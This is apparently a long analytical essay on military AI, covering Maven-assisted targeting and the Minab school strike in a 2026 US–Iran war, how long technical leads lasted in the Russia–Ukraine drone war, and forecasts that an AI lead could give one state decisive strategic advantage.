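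The first day of the strikes is the most quoted but probably the least informative about AI's role in finding targets, because CENTCOM already had a database of thousands of potential targets. Former officers told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that analysts had built up such a list over decades from satellite pictures and other intelligence. They also said that today's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed ones such as barracks.

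Maven probably helped more with turning the list into a plan. Before the first bombs fell, it had prepared more than 1,000 strike options for commanders, according to NDTV. Matching that many targets with aircraft, missiles and times is the sort of problem that software solved very quickly in the DASH experiments. A large staff could also have done it in a few weeks, and the Pentagon had been preparing for a war with Iran for much longer.

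Fusion should matter more once an enemy has scattered and started moving its launchers, but CENTCOM's totals don't separate strikes on those targets from planned strikes. The totals do show the pace dropping. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) puts the average for the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, well above the average for the whole 38 days.

Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, also calculates that 500 targets a day leaves under three minutes to consider each. That assumes one person reviews every target in turn. If 100 reviewers each worked an eight-hour shift, they could spend more than an hour and a half on each target. The actual time depends on how many reviewers there were, which the Pentagon hasn't published.

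It is not clear that the military has reached the goal of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and Vision of Humanity takes this as apparent confirmation that the goal has been met. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, so officers would have had to make 24 decisions about every target to reach it.

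The clearest gain was in protecting aircraft rather than finding targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time threat intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A transport aircraft flying at 500 km/h covers about 170 to 250 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, but only about 400 metres in three seconds. With the old delay, a crew could have flown over a missile battery before hearing about it.

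Conley was praising his own command's tools, and he gave no count of aircraft saved. But the figure is specific, and what it describes would plausibly keep crews alive.

### Where the time goes

Conley's numbers are also useful for working out how much a faster step shortens a whole strike. Suppose a kill chain takes 60 minutes and AI cuts one of its steps from 30 minutes to three seconds. That step is now 600 times faster, but the other steps still take 30 minutes, so the strike takes 30 minutes and three seconds, about half as long as before.

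Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

When *p* is one half, the result can approach 2 but never reach it, however fast the software becomes. The table applies the rule to the same 60-minute chain and includes the anonymous official's factors of ten and fifty.

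| What changes | The 30-minute step now takes | Everything else takes | Whole kill chain | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | none |
| Step becomes 10 times faster | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.8 times |
| Step becomes 50 times faster | 36 seconds | 30 minutes | 30 min 36 s | 1.96 times |
| Step becomes 600 times faster | 3 seconds | 30 minutes | 30 min 3 s | just under 2 times |
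| Step takes 3 seconds and the rest shrinks by a third | 3 seconds | 20 minutes | 20 min 3 s | 3 times |

On these assumptions, image recognition saves 27 minutes, and the language model's further fivefold gain saves less than two and a half. The last row does much better through ordinary changes, such as keeping an aircraft closer to the target or getting a lawyer's opinion sooner.

Some of the remaining time is spent on physical steps, such as flying to the target. In the 2003 attempt to kill Saddam Hussein, the bomber took about 12 of the 60 minutes to arrive. Software that made all the staff work instantaneous would have made that strike at most five times faster.

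This arithmetic matters much less for a cockpit warning because the chain is so short. Once the pilot knows about the missile battery, turning away takes seconds, so nearly all of the delay was in getting the message to the cockpit. The same gain in one step could therefore transform the defence of an aircraft but only halve the time needed to hit a building.

Besides time, a campaign is limited by its supply of weapons, people to check the targets, and targets worth striking. Target checking failed on the first morning of the war.

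### The school in Minab

American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, about an hour after the bombing started. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45 a.m. (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel army, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall separated the school from the base by 2016.

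The number of dead is in dispute. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Newsweek has used 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182, according to Egypt Independent. Other outlets give 168 as the total, and some early reports said 175 or about 180. Some of the difference may come from reporters repeating the Iranian figure for children as the total. The UN mission's count is probably the best available, because neither warring government produced it.

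Washington has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike on the school, but the UN mission attributes it to the United States, and an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. There is wide agreement that the basic cause was American records that still listed the site as military. Just Security traces the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

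AI's role is less settled, and early and late reports give quite different accounts of it. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be to blame. Albergotti's sources said that people had put the compound on the target list long before, and that AI would probably not have made the same mistake. A scan of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school.

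In September Bloomberg reported, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, that Maven had recommended the site for the first day and that some CENTCOM staff had put too much confidence in its recommendations. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, gives more detail, but its headline goes well beyond the findings. In 2019 an analyst had noticed that the site was changing, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab.

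These accounts are more consistent than their headlines suggest. People made the error years before the war, and Maven passed it on along with a recommendation. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack, and General David Petraeus, a former CENTCOM commander, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment, not the findings of an inquiry.

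Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that platform was Maven, the staff who say they were waiting for a warning had already received some. If it was another system, one program had flagged the data as old, but the program making recommendations lacked that information. The Pentagon's report could probably settle whether the platform was Maven. Investigators sent findings to CENTCOM in April, and Cooper said in May that the inquiry was nearly over, but the Pentagon had not published the report by 26 November.

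Whichever version is right, intelligence fusion failed. Maven is meant to connect systems that don't share data, but the analyst's note was in a system it hadn't reached. Adding sources also creates false confidence if they all repeat the same old label. If ten maps copy "naval base" from one database entry, they provide only one piece of evidence.

RUSI's analysts call Minab a human error because commanders and analysts are accountable for the data. RUSI is right about who is responsible, but a planner deciding whether to buy such a system also needs to know whether it makes errors like this more or less likely. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-reviews intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. Software could therefore have helped here,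 and Albergotti's sources may be right that using more AI to check the list would have saved the school.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He also warned that AI that copies existing practice will repeat the unexamined assumptions in that practice faster.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm staff, who might have caught the mistake, by about 90%, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. If the team had seven eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent about 34 minutes on each target, and one person about three. No civilian harm specialist looked at Minab, though three minutes might have been enough to identify the school, which had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

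### After the list ran out

By July, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources. In the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) compares this with Korea and Afghanistan, where American leaders faced a similar problem long before Maven. Faster targeting brings the problem on sooner. A list of 13,000 targets lasts 130 days at 100 targets a day, but 38 days at the pace of the 2026 strikes.

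Iran still had ways to fight, although a commander could reasonably read an empty list as success because the planned work is done. On 7 July, three merchant ships were attacked off Oman, and American aircraft struck Iran again within hours, according to ABC13 Houston's *CENTCOM launches 'powerful' airstrikes in response to Iranian attacks* (2026). Each government accused the other of breaking the interim deal they had reached in June. That month an analyst said the Strait of Hormuz was back to the worst case, in CBS News' *Strait of Hormuz "back to the worst case scenario" amid escalating attacks*.

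Iran's remaining forces, such as small boats, mobile launchers and minelaying crews, were the kind of target that fusion is supposed to be good at finding. Maven may well have found many of them, but the few it missed were enough to threaten shipping. An army trying to stop an invasion, by contrast, can settle for destroying 90% of the tanks.

By September the United States had moved to a different kind of pressure, striking at least two Iranian oil tankers under what Altman (2026), in *Iranian Oil Tankers In The Cross Hairs Of New U.S. Campaign*, calls a tanker-for-a-tanker policy. The policy aimed to increase Iran's losses for each attack it made. Loaded tankers are easy to find, so better target detection would have helped little.

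The situation has eased somewhat since then. Oil prices were falling slowly in late November even as attacks continued, according to CBS News' *Oil prices continue slow decline despite ongoing attacks on tankers*. But CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that Iran was still claiming in early December that tankers were hitting mines. At the end of November, O'Connor described the strait as effectively blockaded, with only a few oil tankers risking the passage, and said Iran was still striking the American military presence in the region.

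### Whether the United States met its aims

Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders and threaten the region.

Cooper's use of "degrade" sets a low bar, because a country that can still fire half as many missiles as before has been degraded, and after 13,000 strikes Iran surely could fire fewer. The part of the claim about threatening the region is easier to test. Nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces and foreign ships outside its territory. The claim may have been a fair description of Iran's capacity in April, but it was a poor guide to how Iran would use the capacity it kept.

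Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, attributes the gap to leaders who "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He told Newsweek that the military uses targeting systems to produce as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that these systems don't address whether a faster pace of strikes leads to victory.

The conflation is much older than the software, as Newsweek's comparison with Korea suggests. Feldstein calls the problem "emerging", and the best argument for that word is that AI makes the wrong measure more tempting. A president can announce the 1,000 targets that a dashboard shows on the first day, but no dashboard shows whether shipowners feel safe. Even so, the administration's changing war aims would have caused trouble with any targeting system, and former officials told Newsweek that the AI had largely done what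 its designers intended.

Arquilla blames the strategy, arguing that strategic air power failed yet again in Iran, with or without AI. If bombing alone seldom makes governments give in, using AI to bomb faster will reach the same limit sooner. His argument would be stronger if a slower campaign against a similar opponent had done better, but there is no obvious example.

AI may also have prevented something worse. Without quick planning, strikes on the first nights would have hit fewer missile launchers, and Iran might have killed many more Americans, Israelis and people in the Gulf. Nobody can test this, and even if AI did have this operational benefit, the war could still have been a political failure. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have both acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republicans' defeats in the November midterm elections.

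### Venezuela, January 2026

The best example of a quick success with AI is the January 2026 raid in Caracas, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him out of the country within hours. According to CSIS, press reports say the Pentagon used Claude in the operation through an unidentified Palantir system. NDTV also mentions Claude's use in the raid, but neither account explains what the model did.

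AI could plausibly have helped with the raid. Albergotti's sources say today's military AI is designed for moving targets like Maduro. To track a man who may change where he sleeps, analysts have to combine small clues from many sources before the clues are out of date. But if Claude only summarised reports for a planning staff, the raid might have gone much the same without it.

The operation is also a poor comparison for the war on Iran because its immediate aim was much narrower. The aim was to capture Maduro, and that was complete once he was on an American ship. The United States and Israel found and killed Khamenei on the first day in Iran, but this settled very little because they wanted the Iranian state to change its behaviour, and that state could still retaliate, for example by mining a strait. In Caracas, Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government. The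 raid was therefore a strategic success if Washington wanted only to remove Maduro, but a more doubtful one if it wanted to replace those who ruled with him.

Quick victories over much weaker states also happened before AI. American troops invaded Panama in December 1989, and its ruler, Manuel Noriega, surrendered two weeks later. The Maduro raid was faster and needed no invasion. AI may have contributed to the difference, but so may 36 years of improvements in surveillance, helicopters and special forces.

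## How long each technical lead lasted

The raid in Caracas ended before the losing side could learn from it, but Russia and Ukraine have had almost five years to study each other's weapons. For the better-known innovations, we can tell at least roughly when one side fielded them, when the other side countered or copied them, and how much of their effect remained.

| Innovation | First in use | Reply | What became of the effect | What slowed the reply |
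|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that homes in on radars | Ukraine, summer 2022 | Russian crews switched off their radars or shot the missiles down, by March 2023 | Faded within months | Very little; it mostly took new habits |
| GMLRS guided rockets | Ukraine, summer 2022 | Russian air defences learned to intercept them, from 2023 at the latest | Successful hits fell from nearly 70% to about 30%, then often to 8% | Crews, radars and software all had to adapt |
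| Lancet loitering munition | Russia, 2022 | Nets around Ukrainian guns by August 2023, then shelters in 2024 | Still effective in 2024, when Russia fired many more | Shelters take labour, and guns still have to fire |
| Shahed-type drones | Russia, autumn 2022, bought from Iran | Cheap interceptor drones, from 2025 | Ukraine stops most of them, but Russia launches far more | Ukraine had no cheap weapon that could catch them |
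| AI terminal guidance | Both sides, by 2024 | Each had its own version | No clear lead for either | |
| Fibre-optic drones | Russia, spring or summer 2024 | Ukrainian versions in combat by spring 2025 | Russia lost its monopoly, but jamming still doesn't work | Kyiv at first saw no need for them |
| V2U, a drone that picks its own targets | Russia, by June 2025 | None known | Unknown | |
| Interceptor drones | Ukraine, by spring 2025 | Russian interceptors by summer 2025, and faster Shaheds | Reduced, still large | Russia had to put jet engines on its drones |
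| Starlink on Russian drones | Russia, November 2025, widely in January 2026 | SpaceX cut the terminals off on 1 February 2026 | Most of the extra range disappeared | Ukraine had to register its own terminals |

Only terminal guidance and the V2U clearly use AI. The other weapons have longer and better records, and any advantage from AI has to last against the same enemy engineers.

### Guided rockets and loitering munitions

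The best-measured decline is in the accuracy of GMLRS, rockets that steer to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation. According to Ukrainian military data in RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), their hit rate was nearly 70% in 2022, around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often close to 8% in 2025. A HIMARS launcher carries six rockets. If each hits or misses independently, the chance that at least one hits is over 99% at a 70% hit rate, 88% at 30%, and 39% at 8%. On average, two hits take about three rockets at 70% and 25 at 8%.

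Ukraine was asking its allies for more rockets, so it had little reason to understate how well they worked. But "often close to 8%" may describe the worst cases rather than the average. The figures also don't separate the causes of the decline. RUSI credits Russian air defence crews, who learned to track the rockets. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) calls the jamming of navigation signals crucial to degrading precision strikes, so jamming probably contributed too.

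RUSI reports that good intelligence, jamming and the right mix of weapons can bring the rockets' hit rate back up, but the extra preparation slows the pace of strikes and puts some targets out of reach. Before the hit rate collapsed, the lead had already helped Ukraine retake most of Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson in autumn 2022.

Defenders also lose their leads. In areas protected by American Patriot batteries, Ukraine's interception rate against Russia's Iskander ballistic missile dropped to 15% over 2024, according to RUSI's *Iskander*, which describes an improved version of the missile.

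The Lancet kept its edge for longer. By August 2023 Ukrainian gunners were putting nets around their guns. In 2024 Russian crews would shell a position and then send one Lancet after another until one hit. This worked so well that the Ukrainians had to build shelters under several layers of netting and move each gun to a separate position to fire. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) cites a count of just over 1,800 recorded uses in 2024, twice the total for the previous two years.

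They also tried to measure how much the Lancet helped Russia. If Lancets were knocking out Ukrainian guns, Russia should have needed fewer shells, so they compared weekly Lancet strikes with weekly Russian shelling in three sectors. The correlation was about −0.3 in each, so Lancet use accounts for a tenth or less of the variation in shelling. They then tested whether shelling fell in the three weeks after Lancet strikes rose. The estimates suggested that it did, but none was statistically significant. Ukrainian gunners plainly feared the Lancet, but its measurable effect on Russia's need for artillery was small.

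### Fibre-optic drones

Ukraine usually innovates first, and Russia then copies the idea and scales it up, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). Russia was first with fibre-optic drones, but accounts differ on when it began using them. UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber Optic Drones Be Stopped?* mentions sporadic use in 2022, but the Association of Old Crows, an electronic warfare society, dates their fielding to spring 2024. Russian sources cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024) say the best-known model, Prince Vandal, first saw combat on 13 August 2024 in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had just invaded.

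Ukraine captured a Russian fiber-optic drone almost as soon as Russia began using them. According to SOFX's *Russia Deploying Fiber Optic Drones in Kursk*, the Ukrainian drone unit Birds of Magyar was studying it in order to make its own. But CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* reports that Kyiv did not at first think it needed such drones. Trench Art's *A Ukrainian Drone Slipped into a Warehouse* describes how, by about April 2025, a Ukrainian pilot was skilled enough to fly one into a building and hit a hidden tank. Russia's lead therefore lasted between eight months and a year, or less if Ukrainian crews were flying them well before then.

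Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones lasted long enough to matter in Kursk. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that the drones helped make Ukraine's position there unsustainable, and Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. Rob Lee told RFE/RL that the drone unit Rubikon was a key reason for the Russian success. Rubikon flew fibre-optic drones itself, so it is unclear how much of its effect came from the technology and how much from the crews. Russia also had North Korean troops and was willing to take heavy losses among its own.

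One pro-Ukrainian account, cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, found that 43% of FPV missions ended in a hit and about 31% failed because of jamming. If fibre-optic cables had saved every jammed drone and all of them had then hit, the hit rate would have risen to about 74%, or 1.7 times as high. That is a rough upper limit. The real gain for those crews would have been smaller, because cables limit range and, according to Atlantic Council analysis, catch on trees and pylons. A Ukrainian pilot told the Kyiv Independent that the fibre also glints in sunlight and leads back to the launch point, so crews have to keep moving.

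Russia used fibre-optic drones first but didn't quickly adopt them widely. In summer 2025, one Russian army's group for strikes 5 to 10 kilometres behind the Ukrainian line had 560 drones a day, of which 111, a fifth, were fibre-optic. In Ukraine's National Guard, the fibre-optic share reached 70% in 2026. The two figures are a year apart and cover different troops, but Ukraine, which copied the drones, may well have ended up using them more than Russia.

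### Shaheds and the drones that chase them

Ukraine needed almost three years to find a cheap defense against the Shahed drone. The Sting interceptor was still among the newest Ukrainian designs in May 2025, when CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025) surveyed both sides' equipment. Russia was copying the idea within months. Crews in one Russian army near Kupiansk had interceptor drones by that summer, and Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* shows one closing on a Ukrainian quadcopter in November.

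Meanwhile, from mid-2025, Russia fitted some Shaheds with cameras and radio modems so that an operator could steer them into a moving train. That autumn it began adding modems that relay signals from one Shahed to the next. Some Shaheds now have jet engines, and their speed makes them harder for interceptors to catch, which helps explain why Ukraine was stopping a smaller share by December 2026. Ukraine's interceptors have lost some of their advantage, but they remain far cheaper than missiles.

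### Who led in AI guidance

Neither Russia nor Ukraine seems to have had AI guidance to itself for long. A Russian Lancet drone was locking on to vehicles in January 2024, the year Ukraine bought its first 10,000 AI-guided drones.

Russia may have gone further with the V2U, a small fixed-wing drone that Ukraine's military intelligence described in June 2025. It navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, and its software can find and choose targets. But nobody has published a hit rate for it, so even if it was a technical first, it is unclear whether it picks targets well enough to have given Russia a lead.

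Pilots' opinions also suggest that AI guidance gave no one much of a lead in 2025. An experienced Ukrainian commander told Watling that August that his pilots would never use the lock-on function while they still had a video feed, because it made them much less effective against most targets. The exceptions were air defence systems, jamming antennas and other drones, which have regular outlines. This is compatible with the high hit rates that CSIS reported, since those were for flights where jamming would otherwise have cut the pilot off. The modules have improved since then.

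### The Starlink episode

Russia's shortest lead came from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of about 30 kilometres. In November 2025 Russian crews began fitting it with Starlink terminals, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). Pilots could then see and steer from much further away, and ordinary jammers had little effect. Russia copied the idea from Ukraine, which had already used Starlink to steer its sea drones.

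In January the Russians did this on a large scale. Rubikon claimed hits on vehicles and a locomotive along the highway from Pokrovsk to Pavlohrad, some of them more than 70 kilometres behind the front. A larger Starlink drone, the BM-35, flew as far as Kyiv.

SpaceX blocked the Russian Starlink terminals on 1 February, at the Ukrainian government's request. Ukraine's army depends on Starlink too, so the government had to draw up a list of verified terminals, the first of which were working by 5 February. A Ukrainian brigade in the Zaporizhzhia sector soon reported fewer Russian assaults and FPV flights. Rubikon stopped giving detailed locations for its strikes, perhaps because the strikes were now closer to the front.

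Russian engineers had solved their range problem with Starlink, a service that an American company could switch off. Their lead lasted about three months after the first fittings and a few weeks after use became widespread. Russia still had glide bombs and Shaheds that relay each other's signals, but a Ukrainian drone commander expected the Russians to need about six months to find a substitute for Starlink.

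### Is the cycle six weeks?

None of the reasonably well-dated leads in the table closely fits the six-week rule, which people who follow the war often cite as roughly how long an innovation works before the enemy has an answer. Starlink comes nearest, if we count only the weeks of widespread use. The fibre-optic lead lasted most of a year, and the GMLRS hit rate took until 2023 to halve and until 2025 to reach its lowest level.

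The six-week figure may mix how long a new system takes to develop with how long it stays ahead. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones, told CSIS that the time needed to develop and test a new system had shrunk from years to weeks, or at most several months. How long the system stays ahead also depends on how soon the enemy notices it, decides it matters, and produces an answer in quantity. Ukraine had a fibre-optic drone in its hands in August 2024 and still took months to follow.

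A six-week lead is more plausible for small changes. In 2024 Russia sent hundreds of drone operators to one area near Pokrovsk, with drones that used a frequency Ukrainian jammers did not cover. Several villages had fallen by the time the Ukrainians adapted. Changes like this happen constantly but are rarely named or dated, so a list of famous innovations overstates how long a typical lead lasts.

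Short leads can still add up to a lasting advantage. Suppose each useful innovation keeps its owner ahead for six months. A side that produces three a year has, on average, 1.5 leads at any moment, and a side that produces one a year has 0.5. If both sides learn to copy twice as fast, each lead lasts three months and the averages fall to 0.75 and 0.25, but the more inventive side still has three times as many leads. An army therefore gains more from the ability to keep inventing than from any single invention.

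### Why copies come quickly

Most of the parts are sold to the public. Ukrainian intelligence reported that the V2U's computer was a Chinese-made board carrying an Nvidia Jetson module, which robotics companies and hobbyists also buy. The software is nearly as easy to get. Anyone can download an image-recognition model that can already identify trucks, then train it further on combat footage.

Each side can also learn from the other's wreckage, because these weapons come down on enemy territory every day. Rubikon has a group that reverse-engineers it. Both armies try to protect their equipment. Some Ukrainian guidance kits need a PIN, and in January 2026 Russian developers added explosives to Molniya drones to destroy the Starlink terminal if the drone came down.

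The two armies also buy from the same Chinese factories. Fibre now costs nearly $30 a kilometre for the better grades, up from about $4 in spring 2026, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's summary of a Financial Times report. At that price, the fibre for a drone with a 30-kilometre range costs almost $1,000, about as much as one of the most expensive ordinary FPV drones. Data centres are competing for the same material.

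When both sides buy from the same supplier, they can easily copy each other, but the better-organised buyer has an advantage. Russia buys in bulk through central contracts, while hundreds of Ukrainian companies and middlemen buy separately. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* puts Russia's purchases at 37 million miles (about 60 million kilometres) of cable, enough for two million drones carrying 30 kilometres each. Some Ukrainian manufacturers are considering Starlink drones instead, which Russia can no longer easily copy.

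Tactics spread through video. Units publish their strikes to raise money and morale, and the enemy can see the approach angle, the target and often the place. Rubikon has analysts who study such material. Organisation can be copied too. Ukraine expanded its Drone Line, a group of specialist units meant to strike deeper than ordinary brigades, at the turn of 2025. By summer a Russian army had a different scheme of the same name, which divided 32 kilometres of front into 18 sectors and made drone crews responsible for particular depths.

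### What takes longer to copy

Labelled combat data is harder to get than chips because someone has to film the enemy's vehicles in real conditions and mark what each frame shows. Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform had 5 million such frames. Russia also films the war, so Ukraine's data gives it less of a lead over Russia than over countries that are not at war. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia's most successful military AI comes from firms that also sell to civilians, because they have more varied data and constantly retrain their models.

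In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners so that they could train their own models. A country can end its own lead in data by sharing it. The data also goes out of date as armies fit new cages to tanks and improve their decoys, so partners will need regular updates.

Satellite networks take much longer to match. Russia announced that it would launch the first satellites of its own low-orbit network, Rassvet, in early 2026, but a Russian military blogger called this only a first step towards a large constellation. Starlink has thousands of satellites and took years to build. Ukraine uses Starlink but does not own it, and SpaceX, which cut off Russia, could in principle cut off Ukraine too.

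Rubikon's history shows that pilots and the units that learn from them are slow to build and easy to ruin. Russia founded Rubikon (also spelled Rubicon) in August 2024, partly in response to Ukraine's specialist drone units. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), it puts engineers, test teams, analysts, instructors and combat crews under one command. Manufacturers send equipment to its detachments and get feedback from them without going through the rest of the army.

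This approach worked very well at first. Rubikon concentrated on Ukrainian drone crews, radars, jammers and supply routes, and reportedly destroyed 70% of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. By late 2025 the Kyiv Independent was reporting that Ukraine had in effect lost its drone advantage.

Russia then expanded Rubikon from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to roughly 5,000 a year later, with permission to reach 9,000. This growth lowered its standards and took crews from ordinary brigades. Ukraine had also taken crews from its own brigades when it built up its Drone Line. Only about 270 of Rubikon's people worked in the departments that include research and development, and there were several attempts to reduce or remove its research centre. When its commander left to lead another drone brigade, about 600 people went with him.

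Rubikon was still hitting more targets each month as it grew, so the expansion had some success. But Russia wanted 165,000 people in its drone forces by the end of 2026, up from about 87,000, and was missing its monthly recruitment quotas. Doubling drone production is much easier than doubling the number of good pilots. Russia had copied Ukraine's methods well enough to narrow the gap in 2025, but Ukraine had regained the advantage by May 2026.

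### The spread to third parties

Yemen's Houthi movement, which Iran arms, was using long-range attack drones against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates before 2022, and Bendett notes that the Russian military was watching. Iran then supplied Russia with the Shahed, and Russia now builds thousands of improved ones itself. The United States also copied the Shahed, and American forces fired their version, called LUCAS, at Iran in the 2026 war.

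Meanwhile, Iran was launching Shaheds at the Gulf states. They had American air defences but were firing costly missiles at cheap drones, a problem Ukraine had spent three years working on. In March 2026 Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to the region, where governments could easily afford interceptors but still needed people who knew how to use them.

Armed groups have mostly taken up the cheapest weapons. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, and Hezbollah in Lebanon have both attacked soldiers with FPV drones. Some of Hezbollah's were reportedly controlled through fibre-optic cables. A group with a few thousand dollars and an internet connection can buy the parts and watch instructional videos. None of these groups is known to have anything like Maven or Delta, which need a lot of sensor data and people to keep them running.

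### The leads nobody has published

A table drawn from public sources over-represents leads that have ended, because a lead is often safe to discuss only once it is over. Ukraine could give RUSI its GMLRS figures partly because Russia already knew it was stopping most of the rockets. If a Ukrainian or Russian unit has software that has worked for three years without the enemy knowing about it, outsiders would have no date to put in the table.

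Long secret leads have good precedents. Britain and its allies read German military ciphers for much of the Second World War, and the British government kept this secret until the 1970s. Someone listing the war's innovations in 1946 would have included radar and the V-2 rocket but left out codebreaking, one of the longest-lasting advantages.

Armies also hold weapons back. According to RUSI, Russia has not fired its longest-range air defence missile, the 40N6, in this war, and has used another advanced type sparingly. An enemy can't adapt to a weapon it has never faced, and until the weapon is used, outsiders can't tell how well it works.

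Not all of the missing cases are long leads, since armies are just as quiet about ideas that never worked. But the bias matters more for some kinds of AI than for others. A guidance module flies into enemy territory on every mission, and sooner or later the enemy picks one up, whereas a program that sorts intercepted messages runs on a server far from the front and leaves no wreckage. The war between Russia and Ukraine has shown how quickly an enemy catches up with AI carried on weapons, but very little about how quickly it catches up with AI that stays on a server.

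## What the record implies for forecasts of decisive advantage

Forecasts that one state could use AI to overpower its rivals are mostly about software on servers, the kind of AI these wars provide the least evidence about. The systems in the forecasts are also far more capable than any used in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran. The wars therefore can't settle whether the forecasts are right. They can still provide evidence for or against them, and that evidence is stronger the more closely today's military AI resembles the systems in the forecasts.

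### What the forecasters expect

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. Members of an online reading group argued over the idea in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Decisive advantage in the ordinary sense requires less, since a state could force a rival to give up a disputed province without being able to dominate the world.

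The advantage needed to dominate the world also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might be far too weak today. Dominating a country is harder than destroying it. Russia has been able to destroy American cities for decades, but it can't dictate American policy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that a short lead in AI could be decisive in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had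 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons, and that a lead of only months might suffice if AI improved fast enough.

The Gulf War is a strange model for world domination, though. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, as it intended, but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. The United States removed him in 2003 and then struggled for years to shape what followed. A lead of 20 to 30 years gave the coalition a huge operational advantage and a strategic advantage for a limited aim.

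Defence analysts discuss more specific scenarios, often called wonder weapons. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, described one to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Mitre suggested that it might become so good at breaking into enemy computers that a "splendid first cyber strike" would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger writes that AGI could also reveal where a rival hides its nuclear weapons, or out-plan and outfight human commanders. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* adds advanced drone swarms and new kinds of electromagnetic pulse.

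### How long a lead would have to be

Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is at least ten times the normal pace. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that even a gradual transition could give one side a decisive advantage. By gradual he meant a transition like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. The table converts a lead in calendar years into years of progress at the normal pace.

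| Lead on the calendar | If progress is 10 times faster | If progress is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

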